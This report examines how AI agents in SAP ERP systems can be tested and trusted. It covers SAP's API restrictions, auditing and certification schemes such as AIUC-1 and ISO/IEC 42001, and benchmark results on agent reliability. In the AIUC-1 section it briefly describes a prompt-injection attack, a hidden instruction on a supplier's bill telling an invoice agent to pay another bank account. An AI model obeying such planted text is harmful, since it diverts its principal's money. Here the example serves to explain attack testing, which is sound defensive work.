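A business knowledge graph consists largely of such relationships. Some belong to the customer, such as the link between the shop chain's contract and its discount, while others describe how S/4HANA works. SAP could argue that an outside company that records the second kind for many customers is copying part of SAP's product. SAP has not publicly made this complaint about Shamrock AI and might never do so, but the founders would be wise to prepare an answer.

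### The dispute with customers and analysts

DSAG, the association of SAP customers in German-speaking countries, responded within days. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), the group called SAP's security concerns legitimate but thought the restrictions seemed to go further than was technically necessary. Its strongest objection is perhaps the legal one. The policy refers customers to an online catalogue and product documentation, and DSAG considers it unclear whether these are part of the contract. If SAP can change the catalogue on its own, a customer could sign a contract for one set of permitted interfaces and later find that the set has changed.

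DSAG also worried about the companies that build add-ons for SAP. It said experience showed that these products often use undocumented interfaces, and that some of their makers' business models might collapse. It asked SAP for a clear list of the affected interfaces, more time to change over and a promise not to raise costs. It also wanted the policy to state that SAP tolerates existing connections. DSAG understood that the rules would at first apply mainly to new customers and new contracts. SAPinsider later said SAP would enforce them when contracts were renewed.

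Forrester went further and advised customers to push back. Its *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) appeared in May, after SAP had shown the products that customers could use as approved routes. Forrester is concerned that SAP will first require customers to use these routes and then charge for them. SAP had made its agent-building tool free until the end of 2026 but had not published prices for 2027. The policy also sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale" extraction and does not protect existing connections.

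Forrester believes SAP is restricting its rivals from a position of weakness. Microsoft had more than 20 million paid seats for its 365 Copilot assistant by spring, while most of SAP's agents and assistants were still between preview and full release. The comparison is loose, because people use Copilot mostly for email, documents and other office work. Forrester's complaints about prices and thresholds don't depend on it and are harder to dismiss.

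Events since then have been milder than Forrester expected. Forrester warned that some companies would lose data connections on 9 June, when SAP released a patch to block other companies' tools from extracting data through an interface called ODP-RFC. Under the plan in SAP's slides, customers who depended on the interface could discuss alternatives first and suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. SAP described ODP-RFC as the only interface it had barred "so far". ASUG reported that customers could extract the same kind of data by a newer method, which SAP had no plan to restrict.

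SAP denies that it is closing its systems. In its answers to user groups, it says customers may use any company's AI that connects through an endorsed route based on open standards. The two main standards are Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers pass work to one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to data and tools. Existing connections that use published APIs as documented should continue to work. SAP also promises to talk to customers before it restricts anything.

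These assurances are more lenient than the policy. In the slides, customers use undocumented interfaces at their own risk, but in the policy, outside programs "must not" use them. If the two conflict, the policy will probably take precedence, because SAP treats it as part of the product documentation. DSAG was therefore right to ask for the promises in writing.

SAP's newest reply is its agent gateway. When journalists asked Herzig in October about customers who already use other companies' agents, Herzig pointed to the gateway and promised "full interoperability", Tredger reported. A Salesforce agent could send a Joule agent a request to create an order, and the gateway would check whether it had permission. MacDonald reports that all of SAP's agents can receive requests this way. This answers the claim that SAP locks other agents out, but it doesn't settle the prices or the limits on extraction.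 An outside agent can send requests to SAP's agent but may not be able to reach the records behind it.

### What this means for an outside tester

A tester reads a great deal of data and runs transactions, and the policy restricts both. To check a migration thoroughly, it might compare 40,000 customer records, along with every price, open order and account balance, in both systems. SAP could well call that large-scale extraction, and there is no published threshold to check against.

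How the rules apply to transactions depends on what the AI does. Suppose a language model writes a test, a person approves it, and an ordinary program then enters an order for 100 lamps and reads the invoice. This is probably acceptable, because the AI finishes its work before the first API call. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) supports that reading, as it interprets the policy as aimed at a certain kind of AI behaviour, not at AI in general. But if an AI agent sees the wrong invoice and decides to try another customer, then another product, it is choosing a sequence of API calls, and SAP requires an endorsed route for that. This is a drawback for Shamrock AI, because following up a suspicious result is one of the things that make an agent more useful than a fixed script.

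SAP also prohibits using its APIs for "competitive analysis". A customer choosing between SAP's billing agent and another company's might want an outsider to test both on the same 500 invoices. It is unclear whether SAP would object, so a careful tester would ask first, especially before publishing the scores.

Shamrock AI has not disclosed how its software connects to SAP systems. It could use one or more of the routes below.

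| Possible route | Use in the lamp example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published APIs with fixed scripts | Enter the order and read the invoice in a set sequence | The AI can't choose its next step, and some data may have no published API |
| SAP's MCP gateway | An agent uses tools the customer has made from SAP interfaces | The customer has to set it up, and SAP's system can limit the traffic |
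| SAP's agent gateway | An agent asks a Joule agent to enter the order or find the invoice | The check relies on another of SAP's agents |
| SAP Business Data Cloud or files exported by the customer | Compare prices and discounts in bulk | It can check data but can't run an order |
| The customer's own programs inside SAP | A custom program collects the records for the tester | SAP forbids using such programs to get round its limits |
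| The ordinary screens | Software logs in and fills in the order as a clerk would | Experts disagree about whether the policy allows an AI agent to do this |

The agent gateway is awkward for a tester. If one Joule agent prepares an invoice and another reports it to the tester, both could misread something in the same way, and the tester could miss the error. It would be better for the tester to read the record directly. The MCP gateway looks more promising because the customer can turn individual interfaces into tools for an outside agent. According to SAP's slides, this works with interfaces from both ECC and S/4HANA, so the same agent could query the old system and the new one.

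Agents' use of SAP's ordinary screens is already disputed. This autumn, Salesforce showed an agent that entered suppliers into an SAP system by itself. *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*, reports Salesforce's defence that the agent used the normal user interface and did not call protected APIs directly. Some experts thought this clearly breached the spirit of SAP's policy, while others considered it a grey area. SAP could hardly object to automated screen entry in general, because testing programs have done it for decades, but it may object to an AI agent deciding what to type. Working through screens is also far too slow for comparing every record in a migration.

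Testers could probably do most of the work by using exported data to compare records and approved scripts to run orders. Migration tests also usually run on a copy of the system, where a sudden burst of calls won't delay real deliveries. That makes SAP's stability argument weaker for testers, although the policy makes no exception for test systems.

The policy is likely to slow Shamrock AI's sales more than it limits what the product can do. In May, Forrester advised companies not to sign contracts of three years or more for outside AI that depends on SAP data, unless SAP had agreed to an exemption in writing. A one-year contract with Shamrock AI would be consistent with that advice, but a cautious buyer might still want to know which interface each check uses and whether SAP has approved it. A customer who buys the Tricentis product from SAP has much less reason to ask about this.

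Shamrock AI could try to become an SAP partner. It would gain clearer access to SAP's systems and perhaps a place on SAP's price list. It would also depend on SAP for part of its income, so customers could fairly ask how freely it would report a fault in SAP's own agents.

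## The case for auditors and standards

As an SAP partner, Shamrock AI would depend partly on SAP, but it already depends on its paying customers. In the tradition of financial auditing, a check deserves trust only if the checker answers to someone other than the seller, follows a public standard, and can be held responsible for careless work.

All three conditions matter for AI agents. Suppose two companies each test a billing agent on 500 invoices and call it "validated". One might require 499 correct invoices and the other 475, and without a public standard the buyer can't tell which test was stricter. If a company also loses nothing when an agent it validated fails, it has little reason to turn down a paying client.

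### The three parties in an audit

In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare the accounts, an outside auditor examines them, and shareholders and lenders rely on them. The managers want profits to look good, and the shareholders can't inspect the invoices themselves. The auditor's opinion is therefore useful to shareholders only if the managers can't buy a favourable one.

BCS, the British professional body for IT, likewise describes AI assurance professionals as people who test systems against agreed standards, much as auditors verify accounts. For a billing agent, the seller reports that it works, a tester checks that claim, and the manufacturer's head of billing relies on the result. Once the agent is running, though, the manufacturer makes its own claims, to customers about what they owe and to shareholders about its sales. A report that satisfied the head of billing may not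 be enough for those customers and shareholders, especially if the team that installed the agent also ordered the test.

Companies pay their own auditors, and this has sometimes gone badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after its accounts turned out to be false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to have a board committee, rather than managers, hire the auditor. It also set up a public body to inspect audit firms. It barred auditors from installing their clients' accounting systems, so a firm that did what Deloitte did at Zimmer Biomet could not also audit that client's accounts.

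### How independent is Shamrock AI?

Shamrock AI is a separate company from SAP, and nothing published connects it to the firms that install SAP's software. Ramineni, the Endiya partner, probably meant this separation when he used the phrase "independently validated". An auditor would also want to know, for example, who decides what to test and who sees a bad result.

The auditor would also ask how much losing one client would hurt the checker. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, an audit firm has to take extra precautions if one listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of its fees for two years running. The rule doesn't apply to Shamrock AI, but it is a useful yardstick. Six customers of equal size would each supply about 17 per cent of the company's revenue. With the 15 customers it wants by the end of 2027, the share would fall to about 7 per cent, so growth would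 make the company more independent.

A company checking its own work is a more serious problem. Ramineni also told Business Standard that the product would help companies "confidently automate and transform complex business processes", which could mean testing agents or helping to deploy them. No published account describes Shamrock AI deploying agents for customers, but Bipsiq describes technology that makes agents more reliable, which is close to working on the agents being checked.

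The lost discount shows where that line is. If Shamrock AI reports that the shop chain's 10 per cent discount is missing and the manufacturer's staff restore it, Shamrock AI can test the repair as an outsider. But if its knowledge graph also supplies discounts to the billing agent, an error in the graph would reach both the invoice and the test, and the wrong invoice would pass.

The "Agentic Assurance Model" from CRMIT Solutions is further from an auditor's idea of independence. The paid press release on Business Standard lists its five layers:

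- Behaviour: whether the agent acts as intended and can explain its decisions.
- Orchestration: whether it works reliably across connected systems and handoffs.
- Performance: whether it stays reliable and affordable at scale.
- Experience: how well it deals with customers and employees.
- Outcomes and monitoring: whether it keeps meeting its targets once in use.

The list is sensible, and the second layer would cover some of the faults that arise between systems. But the model is proprietary, and the press release gives no pass marks. CRMIT's innovation chief, Saurabh Gupta, says the goal is to build trust into how agents are designed and deployed, which is closer to good engineering than to an outside check. The one result CRMIT offers measures speed rather than errors: a public-sector project spent 50 to 80 per cent less time on manual lookups.

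No standards body appears to have defined "agentic assurance", so any company can give the name to its own method.

### The British plan for a profession

The United Kingdom is trying to turn AI assurance into a profession with its own rules. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It also says the quality of what they sell is unclear. When it was published, none of the existing certificates of competence came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

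The government considered certifying the people who check AI systems, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two, and it suggested AI auditing as a useful first specialism. The plan didn't cover certifying AI products, so a buyer may one day be able to hire a certified auditor through the scheme, but the scheme won't certify a billing agent.

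In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS. The other members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The consortium has until mid-2027 to produce a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics covering independence and accountability, probably with a professional register, so a company buying checks on its agents in December 2026 can't yet rely on any of these.

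AI sellers are also involved in the work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that the trade association will lead an industry advisory group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These companies know how the systems work, but some would also gain from a standard that is easy to meet.

The market forecasts look shaky. The government forecasts a market of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, nearly 19 times the 2024 level. In the BCS announcement that repeats this figure, Sue Daley of techUK speaks of six-fold growth over the next decade. Neither forecast is much help in estimating how many companies will pay for checks on ERP agents. Accountants see some demand, since ICAEW (2025), the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, reported that firms were already offering third-party AI assurance while questions remained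 about what good work looks like.

The government also found that assurance providers often can't get the information they need, because clients fear exposing secrets or don't keep good records of their systems. A certified auditor would have this problem as much as a start-up does, and SAP's rules on data extraction could make it worse.

### What an ISO certificate covers

A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to run its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the system's documents and design, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year to maintain it.

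At the lamp manufacturer, such an auditor might ask who approved the billing agent, which risks the company had recorded, and what staff do when a customer reports a wrong invoice. These are good questions that many companies would struggle to answer. But if the company's procedure calls for a test on 50 sample invoices, and none of them is for a customer with a special discount, the manufacturer can follow the procedure fully and still charge the shop chain $5,000.

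Certifiers also need to be checked, and UKAS assesses them under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were nearing the end of UKAS's first round of assessments, with 12 more behind them. One of the seven was BSI, which now describes itself in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS and its American and Dutch counterparts.

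Accredited certification offers the most complete chain of responsibility available for AI, because the company answers to a certifier and the certifier answers to an accreditation body. Accreditation is evidence that a certifier can judge management systems competently and impartially, but nobody in the chain has to test whether a particular agent gets the price on an invoice right.

### AIUC-1 and its insurance

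AIUC-1 is a standard written for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched to combine insurance, audits and certification. AIUC launched with a $15 million seed round (Fortune, 2025), three times the size of Shamrock AI's. The standard has 51 requirements, with outside attack tests every quarter, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

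*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The client chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in their safeguards, helps the client close them, and then tests the agents for invented facts, data leaks and unsafe actions. An audit firm reviews the evidence at the end. Sigman works for one such firm, Schellman. Another, Sensiba, says that auditors must examine the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. Both firms sell these audits, but the process they describe examines the agent more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

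A hostile prompt for an invoice agent might be an instruction to pay a different bank account, printed in tiny text on a supplier's bill. Ordinary migration tests would probably not include one, because they use normal business documents. Attack tests would miss the lost discount, because the billing agent invents nothing and takes only permitted actions.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser finds further gaps in AIUC-1. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. A seller could certify its customer-service agent and show the certificate to someone buying its billing agent. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. He also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual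 audit.

AIUC's own position is awkward because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and gave many inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a certified agent that failed. That is a real incentive, and Shamrock AI has announced nothing like it. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss falls on AIUC rather than on other insurers.

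The insurance is new and may be hard to get elsewhere. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI-related claims. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes the first policy backed by AIUC-1, which covers ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents. In August 2026 Lovable, whose AI builds software from ordinary descriptions, became the first coding platform with AIUC-1 certification. Stan explains that its customers are insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

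Insurance makes someone responsible for the cost, although, as Stan points out, it doesn't settle who was at fault. A manufacturer would still have to read the policy closely, because one that covers agent failures might not cover an invoice that the agent calculated correctly from wrong data. Voice and coding work is very different from ERP work, so these first certificates are weak evidence of how the scheme would suit a billing agent.

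### Testing before launch

Shamrock AI's customers could reasonably answer that they aren't looking for an auditor. A company about to launch an agent wants to find and fix its faults first, and to test again after every change. A four-to-eight-week audit is fine for a yearly certificate but far too slow for a manufacturer that changes its discounts every week.

The worry about who pays is also weaker before launch. Enron's managers paid for an audit that other people relied on, and those people bore much of the loss. A manufacturer that pays for tests of its own billing agent will bear most of the cost of a missed fault, so it has good reason to want the tests to find faults. A similar conflict of interest can arise inside the company if the test report goes only to a project manager who has promised to finish by March. The manufacturer can reduce this conflict by agreeing the pass mark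 before the test and sending the results to the finance director and the project manager at the same time.

Different checks also suit different problems, as the lamp manufacturer's case shows.

| Problem at the lamp manufacturer | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| The migration lost the shop chain's discount | Comparing new invoices with the contract or the old system |
| A supplier's bill contains a hidden instruction to the agent | Attack tests such as those in AIUC-1 |
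| Nobody is responsible for the agent's mistakes | An ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
| The ISO auditors know too little about AI | An assessment of their firm by UKAS |
| Wrong invoices have overstated yearly sales by a large amount | The financial audit |

A financial auditor wouldn't look for one $500 error at a company with billions in revenue, but would care a great deal if the same fault affected thousands of orders. American law requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at most large listed companies the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Once an agent posts invoices to the ledger, the auditor will want evidence that it does so correctly. Shamrock AI's test records could supply some of that evidence, provided the auditor can see how the software decided which invoices were right.

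## Whether missing trust is what holds agents back

Companies will pay for checks on their agents, whoever does the checking, only if doubt about the agents is keeping them out of important work. Endiya's investment and Nallapati's argument about the trust of process experts both rest on that assumption. But a manufacturer might have other reasons to keep a clerk approving every invoice, and testing removes only some of them.

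### Four explanations

Several things could explain why a company doesn't use its billing agent, and each explanation predicts something different. The agent may make too many mistakes. It may be good enough already, but the head of billing has no way to know. The company's prices and contracts may be scattered across six systems, so that no agent could find the right discount. Or everything may work, but the agent saves so little of the clerk's time that nobody bothers to switch it on.

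| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail too often | Low scores in careful tests, and less use by companies that test more | Better agents |
| Companies can't tell how often agents fail | Good agents left idle, few proper tests, and wider use soon after a good result | Assurance |
| Data and systems aren't ready | Companies with connected data get much more from the same agents | Data cleaning and integration |
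| The gains are too small | Agents that work but hardly change profits | Cheaper agents or reorganized work |

Assurance directly solves only the problem of an unknown failure rate. It can help with the others, since a test report shows developers where an agent fails, and Shamrock AI's data validation should find bad records. But if a test shows that the agent gets one invoice in ten wrong, the manufacturer learns that it should keep its clerk. That result is worth paying for once, but selling the manufacturer a new test every year is much harder.

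The explanations also feed one another. A company that doesn't trust its agents gives them minor work, and minor work brings small gains.

### Reliability over many steps

An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still often fail at the whole task. If a task has n independent steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. An order for lamps might take 20 steps, from finding the customer to posting the sale in the ledger. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete about 82 per cent of these orders correctly. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete only about 36 per cent correctly.

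Real steps are not independent. An agent that picks the wrong customer at the start will probably get the price, address and invoice wrong too. Some orders are also harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on the 90 per cent of orders that are ordinary, but gets each step right only half the time on the 10 per cent with special terms. Its average accuracy is still 95 per cent per step, but about 90 per cent of orders come out right, instead of the 36 per cent expected if steps were independent. The failures are in the orders with special terms, which the company could leave to a clerk if it could identify them.

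Checking and retrying can also change the result a lot. Say that a check after each step notices 90 per cent of the errors and never objects to a correct step, and that the agent gets one more try with the same 95 per cent chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993,

and the 20-step order succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. If the check notices only half the errors, the figure drops to about 59 per cent. A retry is useless when the cause is still there. The agent that can't find the shop chain's discount in S/4HANA will look again, find no discount again and charge $5,000 a second time.

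The same arithmetic shows how much testing it takes to learn a failure rate. An agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 in a row right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the head of billing therefore needs to see roughly 300 invoices, similar to the real mix, processed without an error. Few demonstrations are nearly that extensive. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends repeating the same tasks, with more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences.

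### How agents score on business work

Agents have improved very quickly over the past year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 240 whole projects that freelancers originally did for pay, half of which had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's newest general model scored 41.3 per cent, according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other three models with a score in the same table are between 18 and 21 per cent.

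That is a huge change in 13 months, but the index is a poor guide to how well agents would handle billing. Its projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis, but none that require dealing with people. It also counts how many projects an agent can complete, whereas a billing department needs to know whether the agent will do the same routine job correctly every time.

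In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 555 tasks involving customer records, such as refunds, bookings and support requests. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change the records. It succeeds at a task only if it passes every check for that task. The checks may cover the agent's actions, their order, its replies and the final state of the records. The systems scored between 64 and 84 per cent. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average score of 56 per cent.

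The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5 per cent over three rounds and completed 78.2 per cent of the tasks in all three. If its failures had been random, it would have completed only about 63 per cent in all three rounds. Its failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, much like the orders with special terms. This is encouraging for a seller of assurance, because sound tests can sort the tasks an agent handles dependably from those it doesn't.

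The same experiment shows how easily a company could misjudge its agent. Judging the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined only by their replies to the customer would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. One agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, actions and order of work all passed, and the error showed only in the records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Salesforce sells agents for this kind of work, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

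Agents score lower on finance work. For *CFAgentBench*, Srivastava (2026) built a simulated construction company with accounts, payroll and bank portals, and ran three open-weight (downloadable) models five times on each of 40 tasks. The best model succeeded in 67 per cent of runs but completed only 38 per cent of the tasks in all five. If each run had an independent 67 per cent chance of success, it would have completed about 14 per cent of the tasks every time, so here too the failures cluster in particular tasks. When a task involves a payment, the agent has to prepare it and then stop for human approval, and even a correct payment counts as a failure if the agent makes it without approval. The exact scores don't mean much with so few tasks and no leading commercial model, but the gap between succeeding in one run and succeeding in all five is harder to dismiss.

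The most relevant test for Shamrock AI is ERP-Bench, which uses a real ERP system, the open-source program Odoo. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) turned interviews with ten ERP practitioners into the test's 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. In one of the easy tasks, four customers have ordered 32 office sound panels and the warehouse holds 27. One supplier is cheap but takes 18 days, which is far too late. Another delivers in three days at a price that breaks the company's profit rule. The reference solution covers the shortfall of five by buying 11 panels from a third supplier, whose minimum order is 11.

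A program then inspects the ERP records, running an average of 84 checks per task. Over 15,000 attempts, agents met all the requirements 25.9 per cent of the time and found the best possible plan 17.4 per cent of the time. These averages combine stronger and weaker set-ups. Given five tries at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks through Odoo's programming interface and 38.3 per cent when it worked from screenshots. The models date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Agentic Labs, where Ivanov works, paid for the research.

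When agents kept to the rules, their plans were usually close to the best one, so they lost most of their marks by breaking stated requirements and few through poor judgement. A checker can look for broken requirements much more easily than it can judge whether a plan was wise.

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated runs. When agents could use Odoo's programming interface, they solved 70.5 per cent of the easy tasks and 22.3 per cent of the hard ones, but a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for ERP systems, leaves out that measure because it rewards retries, which isn't how companies would use the agents. It instead reports the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs. That is surely the better measure for invoices, because customers need every invoice to be correct.

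Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents become more consistent as they become more able. At Princeton, they ran each task in two older tests five times on each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability rose only a little in those 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on general research tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in customer service. One of their measures gives a task full marks for consistency if every run succeeds or every run fails, and none if half succeed. An agent that always forgets the shop chain's discount would therefore get full marks, so a buyer needs to see accuracy as well.

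These results support the view that agents still fail too often to run most business processes alone. They also support part of Shamrock AI's case. An agent that fails on a fifth of its tasks may be dependable on many of the rest, but a company can't rely on it for those tasks until it knows which ones they are.

### What companies report

Company surveys measure opinions, often for firms that sell a solution, but they also show where agents are spreading. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents beyond pilots rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, so doubt isn't keeping agents out of large companies altogether. However, respondents most often reported this wider use in IT, knowledge management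 and software engineering, where a mistake doesn't usually go straight onto a customer's invoice.

Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, essentially unchanged from 39 per cent in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), even though use had grown. This fits the explanation that the gains are too small, but it would also fit missing trust if companies are giving agents only safe and minor jobs. The figure covers all AI, so it can't show which explanation is right for agents.

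Cost is part of the problem too. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. In ERP-Bench, a single task cost about $5 with either of the two leading models when the agent used Odoo's programming interface, but $77 when Claude Opus 4.7 worked through a web browser. A clerk could easily do the task for less than $77. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of the companies with the largest profit gains had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, so it has an interest in that finding.

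Surveys with direct questions about obstacles have produced conflicting results. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), the top barriers were reliability (43 per cent), security and privacy (42 per cent) and accuracy (40 per cent), which suggests that the problem is the agents themselves. ChapsVision, which sells AI software to large companies, published the survey itself.

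PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026) suggests that missing trust is not the main obstacle. PYMNTS, a business news and research company, surveyed 65 technology executives at large American companies. More than seven in ten said constraints inside their own organizations limited AI more than the technology did, and 63 per cent named data quality as an obstacle. Only 11 per cent, about seven people, mainly blamed the technology's functionality and accuracy. Almost all the executives were confident in their data governance, yet only 15 per cent said they had mostly integrated their data across the company. Executives may be poor judges of their own readiness, which is a reason to have someone else check it.

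In a survey by Deloitte, which sells consulting on this kind of work, 72 per cent of leaders said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70 per cent didn't feel able to trust and govern agents, and 67 per cent found integration too costly and complex. Most respondents named several of these problems, so solving one may not be enough. Only 15 per cent had agents working together at scale, and many of those used them for work with low risk and low returns. This is consistent with missing trust and small gains reinforcing each other.

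In Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026), SAP's chief executive, Klein, recalled that feedback on Joule was partly positive, but customers said the results were not fully accurate and that business questions required "higher reliability". He blamed the separation of SAP's agent-building tool from its business data, which meant that a customer who built an agent directly on one of Anthropic's models got the same results as on SAP's platform. His account supports two explanations, that agents failed too often and that the data wasn't ready. The diagnosis is convenient for SAP because Klein was presenting a new platform as the fix, but he had little reason to invent complaints about his own company's product.

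None of this directly shows that companies lack good tests. The best evidence that they do comes from the people who build agents. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies connected to a start-up accelerator. Seventeen reported low confidence because they lacked reliable ways to evaluate their products, and only three had structured test data with automated evaluation. The sample is small, and young AI companies differ from large manufacturers. But if the makers of agents can't measure their products well, the buyers probably can't either.

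An older and larger survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), suggests that teams respond by limiting what agents may do. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 per cent of the agents in that survey took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate them. A short limit makes sense, because if each step independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. The survey also suggests that builders want more reliable agents much more than they want formal oversight. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38 per cent of practitioners, compared with 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance.

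Companies' lack of knowledge about agent failures is an obstacle, but probably not the main one. There is at least as much evidence that poor data and how often agents fail hold them back. Shamrock AI's best customers would be companies with usable data and an agent that already does some of its tasks well. A stronger test of whether missing trust holds agents back would be to check whether companies supervise an agent less after receiving good evaluation results for it.

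### Better models and riskier work

Rapid progress could make this testing unnecessary. If an agent can go from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent on freelance projects in 13 months, a customer might reasonably wait for a better model instead of paying $200,000 a year to study the current one's faults. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows in the same Anthropic table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent, its successor 51.4 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9 per cent.

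The usual reply is that companies give better agents more important work. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) describes teams that start with simple tasks and widen an agent's autonomy in stages, testing as they go. Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent send 500 invoices of $100 each and it gets 2 per cent wrong, which is ten invoices worth $1,000 in total. A new model has a tenth of that error rate, so the manufacturer lets it send 20,000 invoices of $5,000 each. Now 40 invoices are wrong, worth $200,000. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews an assistant's work can catch mistakes that would go uncorrected if the agent worked unattended.

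Better agents are also harder to test. Showing that an agent gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong takes about 3,000 correct invoices in a row, ten times as many as showing that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. Each new model may also behave differently in an existing process. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, lists unreliable evaluation and instability after model updates among their main difficulties. A manufacturer that changes models twice a year would have good reason to repeat its tests each time. Even a perfect model would be unable to apply a discount that nobody had moved to the new system.

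This reply is strong for large payments and new processes, but weaker for routine ones. Manufacturers usually limit the amounts a new clerk may approve, review a sample of the clerk's work and correct mistakes when customers complain, rather than test the clerk on 3,000 invoices. If agents become as dependable as good clerks, many companies may manage them the same way and buy outside checks only for work where one mistake is very expensive.

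## Whether AI checks catch the errors that matter

A company that buys outside checks for its most expensive work needs them to find the expensive mistakes. A seller may truthfully report that its AI finds 90 per cent of errors, but the buyer can't tell from that figure which errors the AI misses.

### What a 90 per cent detection rate leaves out

Suppose a manufacturer migrates 10,000 records to S/4HANA and 100 of them are wrong. An AI checker finds 90 per cent of the wrong records and mistakenly flags 2 per cent of the correct ones.

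| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct records | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The staff have to review 288 alarms, fewer than a third of which are real. At ten minutes each, this takes 48 hours, much less time than reading 10,000 records. About 0.1 per cent of the records the checker passed are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all records before the check.

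The ten missed errors could still cost far more than the other 90 combined. Suppose the 90 are misspelt addresses that would each have cost $20 to put right, or $1,800 in all. The other ten each doubled a customer's discount in the move, and each loses the manufacturer $500 a month, or $60,000 in total over a year. The 90 errors the checker caught would then account for only about 3 per cent of the total cost.

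These numbers are for a deliberately bad but plausible case. A misspelt address is easier to spot than a mistaken 20 per cent discount, which looks like any other discount.

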